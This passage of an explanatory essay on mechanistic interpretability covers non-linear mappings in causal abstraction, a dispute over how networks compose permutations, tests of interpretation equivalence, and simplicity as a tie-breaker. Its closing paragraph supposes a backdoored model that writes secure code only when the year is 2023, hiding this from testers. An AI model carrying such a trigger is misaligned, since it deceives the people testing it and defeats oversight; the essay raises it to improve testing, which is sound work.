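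Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that if any mapping is allowed, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof needs a few assumptions, chiefly that:

- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- some pattern of activations in each layer leads to each possible output;
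- the steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers.

Because every input produces different activations, a complicated enough mapping can recover the whole input from them and look up the value that the algorithm would have stored at that point. After a swap, it can output activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the network passes the test even though the mapping has done the computation.

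Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used the task in which a language model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. With a complicated mapping, the proposed algorithm matched the models on essentially every swap, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

They had tested these mappings on sentences that weren't used to train them, which is the usual safeguard, but the same names appeared in both sets. When they used different names for training and testing, agreement collapsed. Test inputs can thus expose a mapping that has only memorised its training data, provided they differ from that data in the relevant way.

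Linear mappings gave more sensible results. In a model with 410 million weights, they came close to perfect agreement only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. This seems a good reason to prefer them, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. Evidence also suggests that networks store some information non-linearly, which a researcher using only linear mappings could miss.

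### A contest over shuffles

Three groups of researchers have disagreed about how one kind of small network works, and they eventually compared their explanations by what each could be used to prove. The network's task is to combine permutations, or rearrangements of a set of objects. For example, there are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and any two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to identify that single one.

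Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each shuffle a so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs, a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

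score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c⁻¹ exactly undoes the combined effect of a and b, which happens when c is the right answer.

They offered four kinds of evidence. The network's output scores followed the formula, and two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in those scores. The input and output weights looked like tables of those matrices, and the researchers could extract the product from the hidden units. Removing the parts they had identified as essential ruined performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

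Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They found that the hidden units sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move a certain card to a certain place. In a typical unit, each of the two inputs contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on its coset. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the combined shuffle moves a particular card to a particular place. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of card and place hold is enough to identify the shuffle.

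They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well, and they tested a prediction that the matrix account doesn't make. The hidden units replace negative sums with zero, so they respond to only half of the sums that fail to cancel. If the units dropped the minus sign instead, they would respond to all of these sums, and the network should do better. When the researchers made this change, the network's error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

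Both groups said they had fully worked out what these networks do. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both had missed. The matrices only rearrange a small set of evenly spaced points. This structure explains why a unit's weights fit the matrix formulas and why they are constant on cosets. It also shows how the units combine, which the earlier accounts had left unclear.

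To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and used compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Checking every pair of shuffles guaranteed 100% accuracy and took 2.2 seconds on average. A proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. The proof based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues give no separate figure for the matrix account, but report that they couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

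The contest established that both earlier groups had found real properties of the units but that neither had a complete explanation. It also showed that some interventions are weak evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions, this time on a network that couldn't have worked by cosets alone, and the results were in the same direction as before.

It did not show that the coset account is false. Turning an informal explanation into a proof requires choices, and here the researchers who made them had proposed a rival account. They admit that their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The new account also remains unproven for about half of the networks. Inspection showed that many of these depart from it in specific ways, so the failed proofs were useful warnings. Even where the guarantee is close to 100%, it shows only that the new account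 is sufficient to prove the network accurate, and a different account might give an equally strong guarantee.

### Whether the rivals really differ

Two explanations may be the same one in different words. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but yield the same predictions. Physicists use whichever suits the problem. If the 45,543 explanations of the XOR network were equivalent in this way, their number would matter little.

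Sun and Toneva (2026) propose, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, Cara's and Dan's accounts are not equivalent, because a network that answered "no" whenever both units were active would fit Dan's but not Cara's.

Nobody can examine every possible model, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. They alter parts of a model that don't matter for the task, which yields variants with the same interpretation. They then check whether the variants' internal activity resembles a second model's as much as it resembles the first's. A score near 1 means this comparison doesn't distinguish the two models.

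They tried the method on networks they had built by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the networks' algorithms sorted the list and two counted. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

This is a good result on networks whose algorithms are known. However, the method compares two models, while researchers usually need to compare two explanations of one model. It also requires them to know which parts of a model don't matter, and the XOR network had 85 different answers to that. In the dispute over shuffles, Stander and colleagues argued that the accounts were not equivalent, because there are 156 families of cosets but only seven basic families of matrices.

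### Tests on which the rivals disagree

If two explanations do differ, researchers can look for an experiment whose result they predict differently. Cara and Dan could settle their dispute by forcing both units to 1. The sum would then be 2, which is more than one half, so the network would answer "yes" and Dan would be wrong. Ordinary inputs never produce this combination, and neither does disabling a unit. Causal scrubbing wouldn't produce it either, because it replaces a unit's activity only with activity that means the same thing.

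Hu and colleagues propose a logic of mechanistic inference for showing what a part of a network does, and not only that it matters. Researchers should state what operation the part is supposed to perform, then predict where and when an intervention will have an effect and what it will leave unchanged. They should choose interventions for which rival accounts predict different results.

Their example of a successful experiment comes from neuroscience. When a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity alone, both might hold a copy, or each might depend on the other. Researchers briefly silenced one half, and its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. The two results suggest that either half can maintain the activity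 and restore it in the other, which neither experiment could have shown by itself.

Under the proposal, researchers also look for what stays the same when conditions change, which is useful for judging the features found by sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that when researchers retrain an autoencoder from different random starting weights, some features reappear almost unchanged and others have no counterpart. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that perfect scores on a test of interpretability were about 4.5 times as common among features that reappear. A feature that appears only with some of the autoencoder's starting weights is weak evidence about the language model, because the language model is the same in every run.

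Choosing tests this way works only for rivals that someone has thought of. The first group to study shuffles could not have designed an experiment to rule out cosets, because nobody had proposed them yet. An experiment may also be hard to interpret if it forces a network into a state that never occurs in use. Dan could say that he only meant to explain how the network handles real strings, and he was right about those.

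Whether that is good enough depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only needs to predict or control a network may not care which of several successful explanations is true. An engineer who wants to know which strings will get a "yes" can use either Cara's account or Dan's, but one who plans to modify the units so that both can be active at once needs Cara's.

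### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When no available test separates two explanations, scientists often choose the simpler one. This rule works well for the mappings that Sutter and colleagues studied. If we count the mapping as part of the explanation, a mapping that contains a whole neural network makes the explanation much longer than a rotation does. Researchers could use measures of description length to decide how much added accuracy justifies a more complex mapping, although those who faced the same choice with probes never agreed on an answer.

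Simplicity is less useful for choosing between explanations of similar size. Méloux and colleagues found that it couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why a completely different account should be rejected because it contains one more unit. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary, as description length does. Someone who had grown up with "grue" would find it simpler than "green". Likewise, Cara's account is shorter than Dan's in a language that has a word for "either" but needs a phrase for "exactly one", and longer in a language where the reverse is true.

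Choosing the simplest explanation therefore brings back a judgement that an empirical criterion was meant to remove, because test results don't determine which vocabulary to use or how much an extra unit should count. But this judgement differs from Ann's feeling that the network is clear to her, because researchers can write the rule down before they see the results, for instance "linear mappings only, and then the fewest connections". Anyone can then apply the rule, and an explanation can still lose to a rival under it.

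Researchers can also test the rule of choosing the simplest explanation that passes. Suppose someone builds 100 networks by hand, as Sun and Toneva did on a smaller scale, and researchers who don't know the algorithms apply the rule to each one. The rule deserves some trust if they are right about 90 of the networks, but not if they are right about 50. Even a good record would be only indirect evidence about trained networks, which may be messier than handmade ones.

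Preferring the simpler explanation is most dangerous when a model has hidden behavior. "It writes secure code" is simpler than "it writes secure code when the year is 2023", and a tester with only 2023 prompts would have had no reason besides simplicity to choose between them. Where a mistake could do serious harm, researchers can use simplicity to choose a working explanation, but they still need to look for inputs on which the more complicated one would be right.
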